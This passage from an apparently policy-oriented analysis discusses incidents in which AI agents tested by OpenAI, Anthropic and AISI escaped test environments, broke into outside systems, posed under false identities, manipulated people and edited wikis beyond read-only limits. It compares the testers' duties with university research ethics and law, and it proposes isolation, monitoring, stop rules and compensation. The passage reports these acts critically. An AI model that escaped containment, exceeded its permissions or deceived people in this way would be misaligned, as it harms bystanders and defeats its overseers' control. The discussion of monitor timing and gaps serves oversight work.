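The organisation that was hit may have had poor security. Some of Anthropic's victims used weak passwords, and OpenAI's agents also used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. Modal's technology chief, whom Willison quotes, said that Modal's own platform was not compromised. An organisation that uses a weak password fails its customers, but that doesn't give a stranger's agent permission to enter. After a breach, the organisation still has to fix the weakness and tell any customers whose data the agents saw, since the tester may not know who those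 customers are.

### What a university team would owe

The closest university case is the "hypocrite commits" study, in which researchers used false identities much as AISI's agent did. The researchers' conduct was worse because they planned the deception and AISI didn't. But they knew which patches they had sent, whereas AISI learned of its agent's activity from a security alert. Maintainers lose much the same time and trust in either case.

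USENIX's 2026 guidelines would have required a university team to identify and reduce the risks to bystanders before starting. OpenAI could reasonably say it hadn't foreseen the first escape, but that defence is much weaker for the tests it resumed in July, after staff had twice seen agents get out. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. In a three-person university team, the person who saw the warning would probably have helped decide whether to continue.

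An ethics board might not have prevented any of this, since a test in which an agent attacks a simulated network formally involves no human subjects. A conference could later reject the team's paper, but a company can publish its own account without such a review.

Criminal law may also treat the cases differently. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the intrusion to the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread across the internet and disabled thousands of computers, and a court convicted him under that law. But the Act's central offence requires intentional access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, even if he didn't mean it to crash them, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. One of Schneier's readers suggests that OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

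Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent. It was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A civil negligence claim wouldn't require intent, though American courts often limit such claims when the only loss is financial.

### Duties and later changes

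These cases suggest six duties for anyone who tests agents. The table shows the changes each organisation has described in response.

| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation by default | Keeps high-risk tests off the open internet | Promises to secure its whole test process and check contractors more rigorously | Must justify each grant of internet access |
| Written scope | Trains models to stay within their task and permissions | Says clearer instructions would probably have helped | Checks that tasks are correctly described and solvable as intended |
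| Live supervision | Requires automated monitoring for its more capable models | Is expanding continuous monitoring | Is adding monitoring during each run |
| A way to stop | Staff should pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | No new rule described | New monitoring will be able to block actions |
| Prompt notice | Promises a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour | No new rule described | No new rule described |
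| Repair and compensation | No compensation described | Is helping victims with repairs; no compensation described | Removed the agents' traces; no compensation described |

Isolation matters most, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment the company considered isolated, so testers also need to supervise their agents. A written scope helps when an agent would otherwise mistake a real company for part of the exercise. It helps less when an agent recognises a limit and ignores it, so the network should also enforce the scope.

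OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. The 30-minute rule is also slow for agents. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, or roughly 80 per half hour. OpenAI's alerts may take up to another 30 minutes, so at that rate an agent could take about 160 actions before anyone had to intervene. OpenAI's longer-term goal of automatic shutdown for severe cases is more suitable.

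Compensation is the most neglected duty. A tester should set money aside before the test and pay for the victim's investigation, staff time and repairs without waiting for a lawsuit. The volunteer who spent June deleting pages from DSEwiki has as good a claim to compensation as Hugging Face but is much less able to hire a lawyer.

Victims also need an account that they can trust. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a review carried out at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The reviewers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic and AISI also plan reviews with METR. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents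 of agent misbehavior and wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data. METR does such work, so it has an interest in this proposal, but a company under investigation has a stronger interest in the result.

### Testing on the open internet

A sealed test can underestimate a model, because real attackers can download tools and look things up. A developer that relies on the result might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Open access can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and might not have seen it on a closed network.

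As in the Minnesota case, the test might have worked on a simulated open-source project, with staff playing the maintainers, without involving strangers. An agent may act differently if it detects the simulation, but a live test doesn't guarantee natural behaviour either, since Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

Some questions may still require the open internet. In those cases, the tester should provide the necessary tools in advance, limit the agent to approved sites, and block it from posting, opening accounts or sending messages. The tester should check these limits before the run, because OpenAI's web research agents edited wikis even though the company had apparently tried to restrict them to reading. Any system the agent is supposed to attack should belong to the tester or to someone who has agreed to the test. Someone with the power to end the run should watch it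 and already have contact details for the sites the agent can reach.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. A team studying how a finished product behaves online can leave such safeguards on, which makes the test safer and more realistic. A team measuring the most a model can do has to remove some safeguards, but it can usually do that on a closed network. AISI removed the filters and gave the model internet access at the same time, which needs a much stronger justification than doing either alone.
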